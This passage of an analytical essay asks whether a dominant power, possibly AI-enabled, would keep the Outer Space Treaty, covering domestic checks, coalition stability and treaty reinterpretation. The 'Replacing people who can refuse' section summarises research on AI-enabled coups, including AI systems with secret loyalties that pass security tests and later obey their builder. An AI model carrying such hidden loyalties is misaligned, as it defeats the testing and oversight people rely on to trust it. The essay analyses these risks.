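If the dominant power is not a single actor, the condition for keeping an agreement needs another term. A single actor keeps an agreement as long as its gain from defecting (G) is smaller than the punishment others can impose (C) plus the weight of its own values (V). In a divided actor, people inside can also impose a loss (D) on whoever breaks the agreement, by voting them out, suing them or refusing their orders. The agreement then survives as long as G is smaller than C + D + V. A lead over other countries lowers C but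 does not by itself lower D.

G also now means what the people who decide on the breach would gain from it, which may be much more or much less than their country would gain.

### Who could insist on the treaty

The size of D depends on who becomes dominant.

| Dominant actor | Who inside could insist on the treaty | What would weaken them |
|---|---|---|
| Elected government | Legislators, judges, officials, voters | Secrecy, emergency powers, a public that wants the resources |
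| Ruling faction | Its own members, and the soldiers and officials it relies on | Purges, or machines that do the same work |
| Company | Directors, large shareholders, essential staff, its home government | Growth beyond what the government can control |
| Coalition of states | Any member whose chips, launch sites or money the others need | The others learning to do without that member |
| AI system | Perhaps nobody | |

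The unitary-actor assumption fits an AI system best, but even copies of the same model might work against one another if they took orders from people who disagreed.

Everyone in the middle column might also prefer to break the treaty. Voters could want the income from a Dyson swarm as much as their president does, and shareholders could want it more. D protects the treaty only if some of these people would lose from breaking it or object on principle.

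### Politics inside a government

In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1969), the American political scientist Graham Allison challenged the unitary-actor assumption, which treats a government as one rational actor. In October 1962 the United States blockaded Cuba to make the Soviet Union remove its missiles from the island. Under the unitary-actor assumption, President Kennedy's government chose the blockade because it was firmer than a protest and safer than an attack. In Allison's bureaucratic-politics model, a decision results from bargaining among officials with different jobs and ambitions, and it may be something that none of them wanted at the start. Several of Kennedy's advisers first favoured an air strike, and the blockade gained support partly because the Air Force could not promise to destroy every missile. At the height of the crisis, an American spy plane also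 strayed over Soviet territory, which Kennedy had not intended.

A government like this might keep a treaty because its departments cannot agree on how to break it. It might also break one without deciding to, for example if its space agency kept extending a mining site under old orders that nobody had reviewed.

The political scientist Stephen Krasner objected in 1972 that presidents choose their senior officials and decide whose advice to hear. On his view, bureaucrats get their way mainly on questions the president doesn't care about. Any president would care about taking the resources of the Solar System, so bureaucratic resistance would protect a treaty's minor terms better than its central one.

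Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) describes negotiation as a game at two tables. A leader bargains with foreigners at one and with legislators, parties and interest groups at the other, and can conclude only agreements that would win enough support at home. Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a leader chooses to break a deal, from involuntary defection, in which the leader wants to keep it but people at home prevent this. For example, Woodrow Wilson negotiated the Treaty of Versailles in 1919, but the US Senate refused to approve it.

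But the people who must consent to a treaty often have no say in ending it. An American president can join a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators voting approve. George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without asking the Senate, and in 1979 the Supreme Court declined to stop Jimmy Carter from ending a defence treaty with Taiwan. Congress can change this, and in 2023 it passed a law forbidding the president to leave NATO without the approval of two-thirds of senators or an act of Congress. It has passed no such law for the Outer Space Treaty.

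Realists know that governments have departments, but they can defend treating a state as a single actor by saying that danger from abroad makes people act together, because states that fail to do so lose wars. A dominant actor, however, would have no dangerous rival left. The Roman historian Sallust blamed Rome's internal conflicts on its destruction of Carthage in 146 BC, after which fear of an enemy no longer held the Romans together. If he was right, a state that achieved complete dominance might become less like a single actor.

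### Why a group might not use its advantage

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asks whether a human organisation with a decisive strategic advantage would use it to take control of the world. He gives five reasons why it might not.

- People value extra resources less as they get more of them, so they rarely stake everything they have on an even chance of doubling it.
- They don't always try to maximise anything. They may settle for a result that is good enough, obey moral rules or act as their role seems to demand.
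- They are unsure what would follow, particularly if the step is irreversible and nobody has taken it before.
- Members of the group have to worry that some of their partners will turn on them.
- Taking over the world could cost a great deal in lives, money and political support.

Bostrom thought that an AI system might lack most of these reasons. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* uses the first to explain why the United States and the Soviet Union, each afraid of losing its own territory, did not attack the other's during the Cold War. This explanation makes sense for the years when both had large nuclear arsenals, but not for American restraint before 1949, when the Soviet Union had no atomic bombs.

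The list is also less reassuring about space than about conquest. A state that sends robots to an asteroid doesn't have to risk its territory or kill anyone, and it can start small and stop if something goes wrong. Of the five reasons, moral rules and distrust among partners seem the most likely to restrain such a state.

### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 to 1949, the United States had a monopoly on atomic bombs but did not use it to rule the world. The mathematician John von Neumann, like Bertrand Russell, favoured attacking the Soviet Union or threatening to, but the government offered international control. Bernard Baruch, who presented that plan to the United Nations in June 1946, insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators. After the Soviet Union rejected it, the United States kept its bombs and built more.

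Some of the United States' restraint came from the way it divided authority. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the bombs to a civilian commission, and President Truman refused to transfer them to the armed forces in July 1948, while the Soviet Union was blockading West Berlin. The generals therefore did not have the weapons to start a nuclear war themselves. But Truman could have ordered a nuclear attack, so the country's restraint depended a good deal on his judgement.

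The United States also probably had no decisive strategic advantage to refrain from using. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found in *The Origins of Overkill* (1983) that the country had nine atomic bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in mid-1948. None was assembled, and assembling one took 39 men more than two days. Only about 30 bombers could carry them. In January 1949, General Curtis LeMay ordered his bomber crews to stage a mock attack on Dayton, Ohio, and not one crew completed the mission as planned.

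That May, a military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40% if every bomb reached its target, but would neither force a surrender nor stop the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe. A government with these estimates had practical reasons to avoid a war, whatever its values and however united it was. The monopoly is therefore weak evidence of how a state would behave if it could win quickly and with few losses.

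The United States did break a promise during those years, partly because of its internal divisions. In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that their countries would keep working together on atomic energy after the war. The agreement was secret, and the American copy went missing in Roosevelt's files. Congress, which knew nothing about it, passed the Atomic Energy Act, which banned sharing atomic secrets even with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. Senator Brien McMahon, the act's sponsor, later said he would have written it differently if he had known about the agreement.

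This looks like Putnam's involuntary defection, but ignorance in Congress was only part of the cause, because Truman's government had already begun to back away from the agreement. Britain could do little about it. In January 1948 it even gave up the right it had held since 1943 to be consulted before the United States used the bomb. It tested its own bomb in 1952.

### Competing companies

To outgrow the rest of the world, a country would have to stop its companies from spreading its technology abroad. Davidson, writing for Forethought, says the United States is not currently coordinated enough to do this, and that many Americans would dislike a policy that shut out other democracies and made their own country poorer for a time.

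Suppose five American companies can each sell a new robot design abroad for a profit of 10. Each sale also helps foreign competitors, which costs each of the five companies 4. A company gains 10 and loses 4 from its own sale, so it sells regardless of what the others do. If all five sell, however, each gains 10 and loses 20. A single owner of all five would sell nothing, because each sale would bring in 10 and cost 20.

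A company with a monopoly on advanced AI would be in the position of that single owner. If no company outgrows the world, it is less clear why a country would. For the United States to do so, American companies would need to share in the new wealth while ASML and Taiwan's TSMC, which makes many of the most advanced chips, did not, even though both have a lot to offer. The American government would have to restrict trade severely to keep them out. Otherwise, foreign governments could tax the new industry in their territory.

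Foreign wealth might not bring much influence over space, though. The leading company could keep its best AI and spacecraft for itself and sell only what customers could never use to compete with it. Germany could then tax its robot factories and still have no way to reach the asteroids. It would depend on another supplier of advanced AI, or on a government that forced the leading company to sell.

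Competition therefore affects the treaty in two opposite ways. It makes a lasting lead less likely, which keeps C high. But it also gives each company a reason to take a good site before the others do, so five rivals could start a scramble for space that a single owner would be in no hurry to start.

### Fifty-one against forty-nine

Partners in a coalition have a further reason to be careful, because they could be pushed out next. In Davidson's example for Forethought, 51 of 100 people outgrow the other 49 and could then split again, 26 against 25. Bostrom made a similar point in 2014 about 100 conspirators. If 60 could push out the other 40, then 35 of the 60 could push out the remaining 25. If everyone foresees this, perhaps nobody will start the first split.

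The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin studied this kind of problem in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). They first find the small groups that would hold together, then work up to larger ones. Suppose that shares are exactly equal, that it takes more than half of a group to exclude the rest, and that everyone wants above all to avoid exclusion and, after that, to share with as few others as possible. Two people are safe, because neither has more than half. Three are not, because two of them can exclude the third and then be safe themselves. Four are safe, because excluding one would leave three, and one of those three would be excluded next. By the same reasoning, the stable groups have 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 members.

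It is therefore risky to join a coalition of 51, because 32 of its members could exclude the other 19. But a coalition of 64 could exclude the other 36 people and then hold together. Fear of being excluded next changes the size of the winning coalition but doesn't protect the people outside it. The coalition of 64 is also fragile, because if one member died, 32 of the remaining 63 could exclude the other 31.

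Besides shared ideology and government power, Davidson gives two reasons he finds less convincing for why the fear of being next might not deter a coalition at all. People who join coups do take such risks, and coalition members might use AI to make binding promises to one another.

If AI-backed promises let 51 partners bind themselves never to split, they would lose their main reason to leave the other 49 alone. But the same technology could let all 100 bind themselves to an equal division, which is roughly what Moorhouse hopes the great powers will do. Whether the technology protects the weaker countries would depend on whether they were included before the stronger ones made their own arrangement.

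### When governments and AI companies disagree

A recent dispute over code-breaking gives some idea of how far an AI company can act against its government. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the US government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. This alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and breaks codes, and the Trump administration asked the companies to pause the work. One fear was that China would steal it.

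On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement that did not mention a pause. They said they had restricted access to their findings and were consulting closely with the government on what to disclose. They also quoted the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

The companies seem to have done what the government asked, despite what looked like open disagreement. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that all three companies had paused, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. One of the two said Anthropic had been holding back since October. The NSA was also considering security clearances for such research and the right to see any significant findings first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was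 right to make these decisions, though he called encryption "a little bit of special case".

The government got this result without a new law. VandeHei adds that the government has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. That suggests the state and its AI companies can act as one when national security is at stake. But the companies gave up research that was probably not very profitable. They might resist harder if the government asked them to give up their main products, or a claim to an asteroid worth more than the company.

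Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was more hostile. The company objected that the military might use its AI for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. In February 2026 Donald Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused it of endangering national security, and the government labelled it a supply chain risk. A judge in California ruled that the label was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). But in September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority wrote that the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might design its AI not to perform some national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

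The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Anthropic's models from its systems and bar them from its contracts. A company's refusal can therefore delay the government and cost it money, but it stops the government only if no other supplier will do the work.

### Replacing people who can refuse

The same applies to soldiers. In August 1991, the heads of the Soviet army, police and KGB tried to take power in Moscow, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. In 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. His superiors replaced him, and the troops went in under other commanders.

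In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over an established democracy. They identify three new dangers. Political and military leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could build systems with secret loyalties, such as military robots that pass security tests and later follow the builder's orders. And a small group could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

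*AI-enabled coups* notes that even dictators today rely on other people to keep them in power. Davidson told Gultasli, in *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, that officials who receive a doubtful order can question whether it is legal or carry it out slowly, and that soldiers must refuse an illegal one. Leaders could instead build AI for "complete obedience". He thinks they will want to, because they will expect their AI to be like a gun, which doesn't refuse to fire.

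For the realist argument, this means that D could fall along with C, because the technology that frees a leader from foreign retaliation may also free that leader from the staff who might have insisted on the treaty. This is the best reply to the objection that dominant actors are never unitary, because a realist can make it while accepting that none has been unitary so far.

Obedient AI doesn't automatically serve one person. If the army's systems obey the generals and the treasury's obey the finance minister, the generals and the minister can disagree, and neither side's systems will refuse an order. The government becomes a single actor only if somebody gains control of all the systems, which the others have good reason to prevent.

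Governments could also choose not to make AI completely obedient. In another Forethought paper, MacAskill proposes requiring AI to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, limiting what even senior executives can do with it, and buying military AI from several providers. Requiring AI to follow the law would protect the Outer Space Treaty only if the AI's instructions counted the treaty as law. Using several providers makes it harder for secret loyalties in one company's AI to determine the outcome. But it also makes each provider easier to replace if it refuses an order, as the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests.

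Scientists' influence also depends on when they object. In July 1945, 70 scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory signed a petition asking Truman not to use the atomic bomb on Japan unless he had first published his terms and Japan had refused them. The petition did not reach him before the bombing of Hiroshima, and by then the army had its bombs and no longer needed the signatories. AI researchers have more influence while their employers still need them to build the next model than they will once AI can do that work.

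### Protection or delay

Division within the dominant power makes a breach of an agreement less likely if many people must consent to it, and more likely if any one of them can commit it alone. Suppose that four bodies, such as a president, a legislature, a court and a space agency, each independently have an even chance of favouring a breach in any given year. If all four must agree, the chance of a breach is about 6% a year. If any one can act alone, it is about 94%. Four companies with their own rockets would be closer to the second case.

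Even at 6% a year, the chance of a breach within ten years is 48%, and a breach that takes resources permanently only has to happen once. Whether the delay is enough depends on how long the lead lasts, because other countries can punish a breach again once the lead ends. The table gives the chance that the lead ends before a breach.

| Bodies that must agree | Lead lasts 10 years on average | Lead lasts 100 years on average |
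|---|---|---|
| Four | 60% | 13% |
| One | 9% | 1% |

A leader who used obedient AI to remove the other three bodies would therefore cut the treaty's chance of outlasting a ten-year lead from 60% to 9%. Real institutions are also not independent. One party may control the presidency, the legislature and the appointment of judges, which makes the four bodies behave more like one.

Division within the dominant actor can prevent a breach, rather than just delay it, if a body whose consent is necessary would never give it. A coalition member that expects to be excluded next might never consent, nor might a court that treats the treaty as binding whatever the government wants. If every such body might eventually agree and the lead is permanent, the breach will come sooner or later.

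## How can a power empty a treaty without leaving it?

A power can stay in a treaty but reinterpret it, changing what people take it to require. Even if its legislature or courts would never agree to break the treaty, it might persuade them that what it wants to do is not a breach. Reinterpretation can remove most of a treaty's effect in six steps.

1. Find a term that the treaty leaves undefined.
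2. Adopt a favourable reading of it in domestic law or policy.
3. Gather partners who repeat the reading.
4. Act on it, starting with something small.
5. Treat the silence of the other parties as assent.
6. Keep the question away from any court that could rule on it.

A government may take the first few steps in good faith, since every treaty needs some interpreting and officials tend to believe readings that suit them. A state that wants to defect can use the same sequence, because each step is small and at least arguable. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that a clear violation would unite other countries while they could still act, but reinterpretation may never produce a clear violation.

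### How practice changes a treaty

Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, lawyers must read a treaty in good faith, giving its words their ordinary meaning in context and in the light of the treaty's purpose. They must also take account of any later agreement between the parties about what the treaty means, and any later practice in applying it that establishes such an agreement. The United States never ratified the Vienna Convention, but the same rules apply as customary law, according to the conclusions annexed to the UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2019).

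Later practice can give a treaty a meaning far from its text. The UN Charter says that the Security Council's main decisions need the "concurring votes" of its permanent members, which seems to require all five to vote in favour. From the 1940s the Council let resolutions pass when a permanent member abstained, and in 1971 the International Court of Justice accepted this as the Charter's meaning.

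The rule favours states that can act. A country with rockets can create practice by mining the Moon, while a country without them can only protest. Laws, court decisions and government actions all count as practice under the UN General Assembly conclusions, and practice carries more weight if it is clear and repeated. Not every party has to take part. Silence may count as acceptance "when the circumstances call for some reaction", so a small country that disagrees may have to keep saying so for decades.

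The same conclusions contain safeguards. Practice establishes an agreement between the parties only if they share an understanding that they know about and accept, so one group's practice cannot do so while others object. That group's practice is then only a supplementary aid to interpretation. Lawyers should also presume that practice interprets a treaty rather than amends it. A private company's conduct does not count as practice, although a government's decision to license the company does. A dominant company would therefore need a friendly government to change the Outer Space Treaty's meaning on its behalf.

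These safeguards would help a judge, but the Outer Space Treaty gives no judge the power to hear a case. The UN General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion without the dominant actor's consent, but the opinion would not be binding. In practice, the dominant actor would decide for itself whether the others had agreed. It is also hard to tell whether a country agrees or is afraid to object. The Vienna Convention makes a treaty void if one side obtained it by threatening force, but a country that keeps quiet because it depends on the dominant actor's chips or medicines may never have received a threat it could point to.

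### What dominant powers do with law

In *Hegemonic International Law* (2001), the Harvard law professor Detlev Vagts considered what international law would look like if the United States behaved as a hegemon, a state that dominates the others. He concluded that such a state would probably want to keep some law, suitably adapted, because the countries it dominates need to know what it expects of them and its companies need rules for trade.

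In a 1903 treaty, Cuba let the United States intervene to maintain a government "adequate for the protection of life, property, and individual liberty", but the treaty did not define "adequate". Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later worked to justify Nazi rule in Europe, admired the drafting because the vague words gave power to whoever had the right to interpret them. The United States had that right, and it sent troops in 1906 and governed the island until 1909.

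According to Vagts, a hegemon can also refuse to join a treaty and then declare that the parts it likes are customary law, which binds everyone. Or it can rank its own later statutes above its treaties, as American courts do within the United States.

*International Law in Times of Hegemony* (Krisch, 2005) found a similar pattern in periods of Spanish, British and American dominance. Dominant states used international law when it helped them and otherwise withdrew from it. They also tried to make it more hierarchical, or replaced it with their own domestic law. An earlier version of the argument, *Imperial International Law* (Krisch, 2004), called this replacement the most characteristic and most overlooked part of the pattern. Domestic law offers the benefits of legal regulation without requiring the dominant state to treat anyone as an equal. Krisch presents his historical cases as illustrations,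 since there have been too few hegemons to test the idea properly.

Seabed mining is a recent example. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives an international authority control over mining the ocean floor beyond national waters. The United States never joined the convention, and in April 2025 Donald Trump ordered officials to speed up licences for such mining under a 1980 American law.

Krisch also disputes one part of the balance thesis, Oppenheim and Morgenthau's view that a state with no equals would have little use for law that treats all states equally. He points out that equal rules often suit the strongest state very well. For example, a rule that lets every country keep whatever it mines on the Moon treats Chad and the United States alike, but only the United States can get there.

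### Who owns what a miner digs up?

The Outer Space Treaty leaves the meaning of "appropriation" open. Article II forbids nations to appropriate any place in space by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or "by any other means", but it does not mention ice that someone has mined and stored.

Those who think a miner may keep the ice point to Article I, which makes outer space free for all states to use. They compare it with the high seas, which no country can own, although anyone may keep the fish they catch there. They can also note that American astronauts brought back 382 kilograms of Moon rock and no government called this appropriation, and that Sotheby's sold three grains of Soviet lunar soil for $442,500 in 1993.

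On the other side, Article II expressly bans appropriation "by means of use". In a 2023 piece for the Stimson Center, an American think tank, Robert Manning argued that extraction implies ownership or licensing rights, which the treaty's language rules out. A related argument is that a government can't give a company title to lunar ice without some authority over the place the ice came from, and Article II denies it that authority.

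The permissive reading seems reasonable for small amounts, and it is hard to explain why governments were allowed to collect Moon rocks without something like it. But these precedents are weak evidence of what governments would accept from a mining company that kept everything, because nearly all of this material was collected by governments for research, and some of it was shared with foreign scientists.

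The United States turned the permissive reading into law in November 2015. Its Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act entitles American citizens and companies "to possess, own, transport, use, and sell" space resources they have obtained. The act makes this right subject to the country's international obligations, but that condition restrains American companies only if someone other than the United States decides what those obligations are. The act also disclaims sovereignty over any celestial body, and Congress had used almost the same disclaimer in the 1980 seabed law. Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017, the United Arab Emirates in 2019 and Japan in 2021.

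The United States then brought in partners through the Artemis Accords, a set of principles for exploring the Moon and beyond that it launched with seven other countries in 2020. The Accords affirm that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation" under Article II. They had 29 signatories when Manning wrote, and Vietnam became the 78th in October 2026 (Shaw, 2026, *NASA Welcomes Vietnam as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*). The Accords are not a treaty, but under the UN General Assembly's conclusions, an agreement about what a treaty means can count in interpreting that treaty without being legally binding.

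The United States has also tried to act on its reading. In 2020 NASA agreed to buy small amounts of lunar soil from four companies, one of which charged a dollar. NASA wanted a precedent for buying and selling lunar soil and didn't need the soil itself. Three landers that might have completed such sales crashed or fell over between 2023 and 2025. The US Department of Energy has since agreed to buy helium-3 from the Moon, for delivery by 2029, according to The American Mind's *Space Law for a Space Republic*.

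Some states objected. In 2020 the head of Russia's space agency compared the plan for the Accords to the invasion of Iraq, saying that a coalition of the willing was bypassing the United Nations. Neither Russia nor China has signed, and they are planning their own lunar station. Unlike the Accords, the Moon Agreement of 1979 calls the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind, but it has fewer than twenty parties, none of them a major space power.

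Opposition among other countries has softened. In 2019 Belgium and Greece proposed that the UN work out an international regime for space resources, but both signed the Accords in early 2024. Saudi Arabia signed in 2022 and then withdrew from the Moon Agreement. Even China may not want a strict reading to prevail, because it would limit China's own mining later. China brought back about 1.7 kilograms of lunar soil in 2020 and more in 2024.

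The UN set up a working group on the legal aspects of space resources in 2021. In 2026 it was still working through a plan, running until 2027, to draft non-binding recommended principles. Its parent committee decides by consensus, so the United States, China or Russia could block any text it disliked.

The American reading has therefore gone through most of the six steps, but it has not become the agreed meaning of the Outer Space Treaty. The treaty has 118 parties (Barentine and Venkatesan, 2026, *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves*), and two of the most important reject the document that contains the reading. With no court to settle the dispute, whoever starts mining first has an advantage, because later arrivals have to avoid interfering with operations already under way.

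### Sunlight, orbits and dismantled asteroids

A dominant actor might want much more than lunar ice. A Dyson swarm would need sunlight, places to orbit the Sun and a lot of raw material. People who worry about a power grab in space sometimes say that building such a swarm is already legal. There are precedents for meeting all three needs. Space agencies have taken samples from asteroids and kept them, satellites have run on sunlight since 1958, and NASA's Parker Solar Probe has orbited the Sun since 2018 without a legal dispute.

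A complete swarm of satellites around the sun would leave no light for other states. Sunlight looks like the easiest case only while satellites catch little enough of it to leave plenty for everyone else. Under Article I, all states are free to use outer space on a basis of equality, and although catching light is a use of space, a complete swarm would end that freedom for the others. It would also be hard to deny that its owner had appropriated something "by any other means", which Article II forbids.

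There may be no point in the construction of a swarm of solar collectors at which it becomes obvious that the swarm is excluding other countries. Suppose a swarm starts by catching a billionth of the Sun's light, about twice what falls on Earth, and doubles in size every year. After twenty years it catches a thousandth, and the owner's lawyers can truthfully say that 99.9% of the light is still available to others. Ten years later it catches all of it. Countries that waited for proof that the swarm was excluding them would have waited until its owner controlled vastly more energy than they did.

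Keeping an orbit permanently is harder for the owner to defend, because Article II's ban on appropriation covers outer space itself as well as the bodies in it. In 1976 eight equatorial countries claimed the stretches of geostationary orbit above their territory, and most other countries rejected the claim as contrary to the treaty. Satellite operators hold positions in that orbit for many years under rules set by the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and lawyers generally treat this as use. Collectors that orbited the Sun permanently, with the same owner replacing each one as it wore out, would look more like occupation. But no agency assigns orbits around the Sun, so nobody would have to approve the arrangement.

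The distinction between a celestial body and its resources is hard to apply when a company mines an entire asteroid. NASA's OSIRIS-REx mission returned 121.6 grams from the asteroid Bennu in 2023, less than two trillionths of its mass. If taking that much is not appropriation, neither is taking twice as much. By repeating that step, a company could come to own every tonne of an asteroid without ever having claimed the asteroid itself. The American law of 2015 seems to allow this, since it grants ownership of whatever a company obtains and sets no upper limit. Some lawyers have gone further and argued that a rock small enough to move is not a celestial body, a term the Outer Space Treaty does not define.

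So the claim that a Dyson swarm would be legal today is too strong. It relies on combining precedents that governments accepted partly because the amounts were tiny, and it leaves out governments' duties to supervise their companies and to pay due regard to other countries' interests. It is safer to say that no rule clearly forbids the early stages and that the law on the later ones is unsettled. MacAskill likewise told readers of Forethought that it is unclear which private uses of space resources would violate the treaty.

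He sees this as a chance to argue now for norms that are harmless at the present scale and would still work at a much larger one. A rule that nobody may take more than, say, a tenth of any asteroid would cost mining companies almost nothing today. It would also give other countries a definite limit to monitor, which the word "appropriation" does not.

### A reading that failed

In 1985 the United States tried and failed to reinterpret another treaty. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 strictly limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles, and Article V banned developing, testing or deploying them in space. President Reagan had since launched the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defence research programme whose supporters hoped to test lasers and other new weapons in orbit.

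On 6 October 1985 Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed tests of new kinds of missile defence in space. The State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, supplied the argument. The treaty defined a missile defence system as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. In a separate statement, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to discuss limits on any future systems "based on other physical principles". Sofaer reasoned that they would not have needed to discuss limits on systems that Article V already banned. On this "broad" reading, each country could develop and test lasers in space as long as it did not deploy them.

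On the traditional reading, Article V covered space weapons of every kind, and the separate statement concerned new technology at the few fixed land sites where the treaty permitted defences. Most of the American negotiators, including their leader, Gerard Smith, said they had meant this. The Soviet Union rejected the broad reading, and European allies complained. Within eight days, Secretary of State George Shultz announced that the broad reading was justified but the programme would keep to the traditional one.

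The administration kept the broad reading, so the dispute moved to Congress. Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, studied the secret negotiating record and told the Senate in March 1987 that the record did not support Sofaer. He also argued that if a president could change a treaty's meaning after the Senate had approved it, the Senate's approval would be worth very little. Later that year Congress limited spending to tests that fitted the traditional reading. In 1988 the Senate approved another arms treaty on condition that presidents stick to the meaning the president and the Senate shared at the time of approval. The Clinton administration formally returned to the traditional reading in 1993.

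Several groups resisted in this case, and a dominant actor might escape most of them.

| Who resisted | What gave them influence | Would a dominant actor still face them? |
|---|---|---|
| The Soviet Union | It could refuse to cut its own missiles | Only if it still had something to offer or threaten |
| European allies | The United States needed their support against the Soviet Union | Only if it still needed allies |
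| Congress | It paid for the tests | Perhaps, unless the project paid for itself |
| Former negotiators | They knew what the treaty's authors had intended | Yes, but they could only persuade |

Congress did the most to defeat the broad reading, and its power to withhold money did not depend on the Soviet Union. This gives some hope that politics inside a dominant state would protect a treaty. However, a space industry that grew by using its own output would not need an annual budget from Congress. Legislators may also like the new reading, since Congress wrote the 2015 law on space resources and the Senate passed it without a recorded vote.

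The traditional reading also survived partly because the space weapons were far from ready in 1987, so keeping to it delayed them very little. A government with working robots and an asteroid within reach would have more reason to fight for a looser reading. The United States left the treaty in 2002, once it wanted missile defences that the traditional reading clearly banned. A power that is prevented from reinterpreting a treaty may simply withdraw from it.

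### Why not simply leave?

Some Americans would like their country to leave the Outer Space Treaty too. The American Mind, a publication of the conservative Claremont Institute, made the case in an essay published after the White House's December 2025 order on space policy. The essay argues that withdrawal would let the United States claim territory on celestial bodies, lease out mining rights as it does on federal land, and build weapons that the treaty forbids. The president could give the required year's notice alone, and the essay predicts that the courts would not block withdrawal.

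*Two futures on the Moon* (The Space Review, 2026) takes the other approach. It also supports American leadership in space, but argues that China and Russia would never consent to a formal change that suited the United States. It therefore proposes to fill in the treaty's unclear principles through domestic laws like the 2015 act and agreements like the Accords.

For a state that mainly wants resources, staying in the treaty has several advantages. Withdrawal reveals the state's intentions a year before it is free to act, which gives rivals time to respond. It also encourages them to leave, as The American Mind admits. A state that stays can still hold its rivals to the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit and rely on the treaty's protection of its ownership of whatever it has launched. Staying also avoids a legal problem, since many lawyers think the non-appropriation principle has become customary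 law, which would bind a state even after withdrawal.

Rivals can copy a reinterpretation, a disadvantage it shares with withdrawal. If American companies may keep what they mine, so may Chinese ones. Between near equals, this might make a cautious leader prefer a stricter reading. It would hardly trouble a dominant power, because the others could claim the same right but would have no means of using it.

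Openly leaving the treaty is still the better choice for a state that wants sovereignty itself, because no plausible reading of Article II would let a government declare a lunar crater national territory. But control over resources doesn't require sovereignty. A company that has permanent machines on the best sites and owns everything it extracts has most of what a territorial claim would give it.

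### Does the effort show that law matters?

A fair objection to the realist argument is that powerful states employ lawyers to explain why they are entitled to what they want. They would not do this if they could simply take it, which suggests that the law constrains them somewhat.

Krisch offers an explanation of that hold. Ruling by consent takes less effort than ruling by force, and people consent more readily to rule they see as legitimate, because they then obey out of a sense that they should. Krisch argues that law can supply this legitimacy only if it keeps some distance from power. If the strong state's lawyers can make any treaty mean anything, nobody will respect the result. A state that wants legitimacy therefore has to keep to readings that others find believable, and so accept real limits.

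A realist can accept all this and say that the limits matter only as much as other people's acceptance does. Suppose an open breach of the treaty gains the strong state 10 but loses it C through retaliation and lost cooperation. A clever reading gains only 7, because the state still has to leave some things alone, but the loss is only a quarter of C. If C is 12, the open breach leaves the state 2 worse off and the clever reading leaves it 4 better off. If C falls to 2, the open breach becomes the better choice, with a net gain of 8 rather than 6.5.

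In this example, reinterpretation is the best policy when C is between 4 and 28. Above 28, the state does better to keep the treaty as others understand it, and below 4, it does better to stop pretending to comply. So the effort states put into legal excuses today is evidence that they still need other states, but it does not show that a dominant actor would make the same effort.

The example leaves out the possibility that law changes what states want, as Krisch thinks it does. He wrote in 2004 that no great power would still consider direct colonial rule over a weaker country, and that its leaders would not need to work out the costs to reject the idea. His claim looked safer then than it does now, because in January 2025 Trump refused to rule out using force to take Greenland.

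American practice in general seems to be moving away from careful reinterpretation. According to Verfassungsblog, a site on constitutional law, the United States used to withdraw selectively and change the meaning of rules strategically, but has recently withdrawn more fully and stretched meanings further. This resembles how a state in the example would behave as its C fell. But the American share of world output is lower than when Vagts wrote in 2001, so a growing lead is unlikely to be the cause. A change in the government's aims, or in how much it values other countries' cooperation, fits the facts better.

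## Why seize space resources before they are needed?

A power that has no use for an asteroid may still want to stop someone else from having it. During the Second World War, Britain and the United States bought tungsten ore in Spain and Portugal largely to keep it out of German arms factories. Preventive appropriation follows the same reasoning, with an actor taking resources before it needs them so that a future rival cannot have them.

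Suppose a leading power produces 60 units a year and its rival 40, and an unclaimed resource would add 30 to the output of whoever took it. If the rival takes it, the leader's share of total output falls from 60% to 46%. If the leader takes it and uses it, its share rises to 69%. If the leader takes it but leaves it idle, its share stays at 60%.

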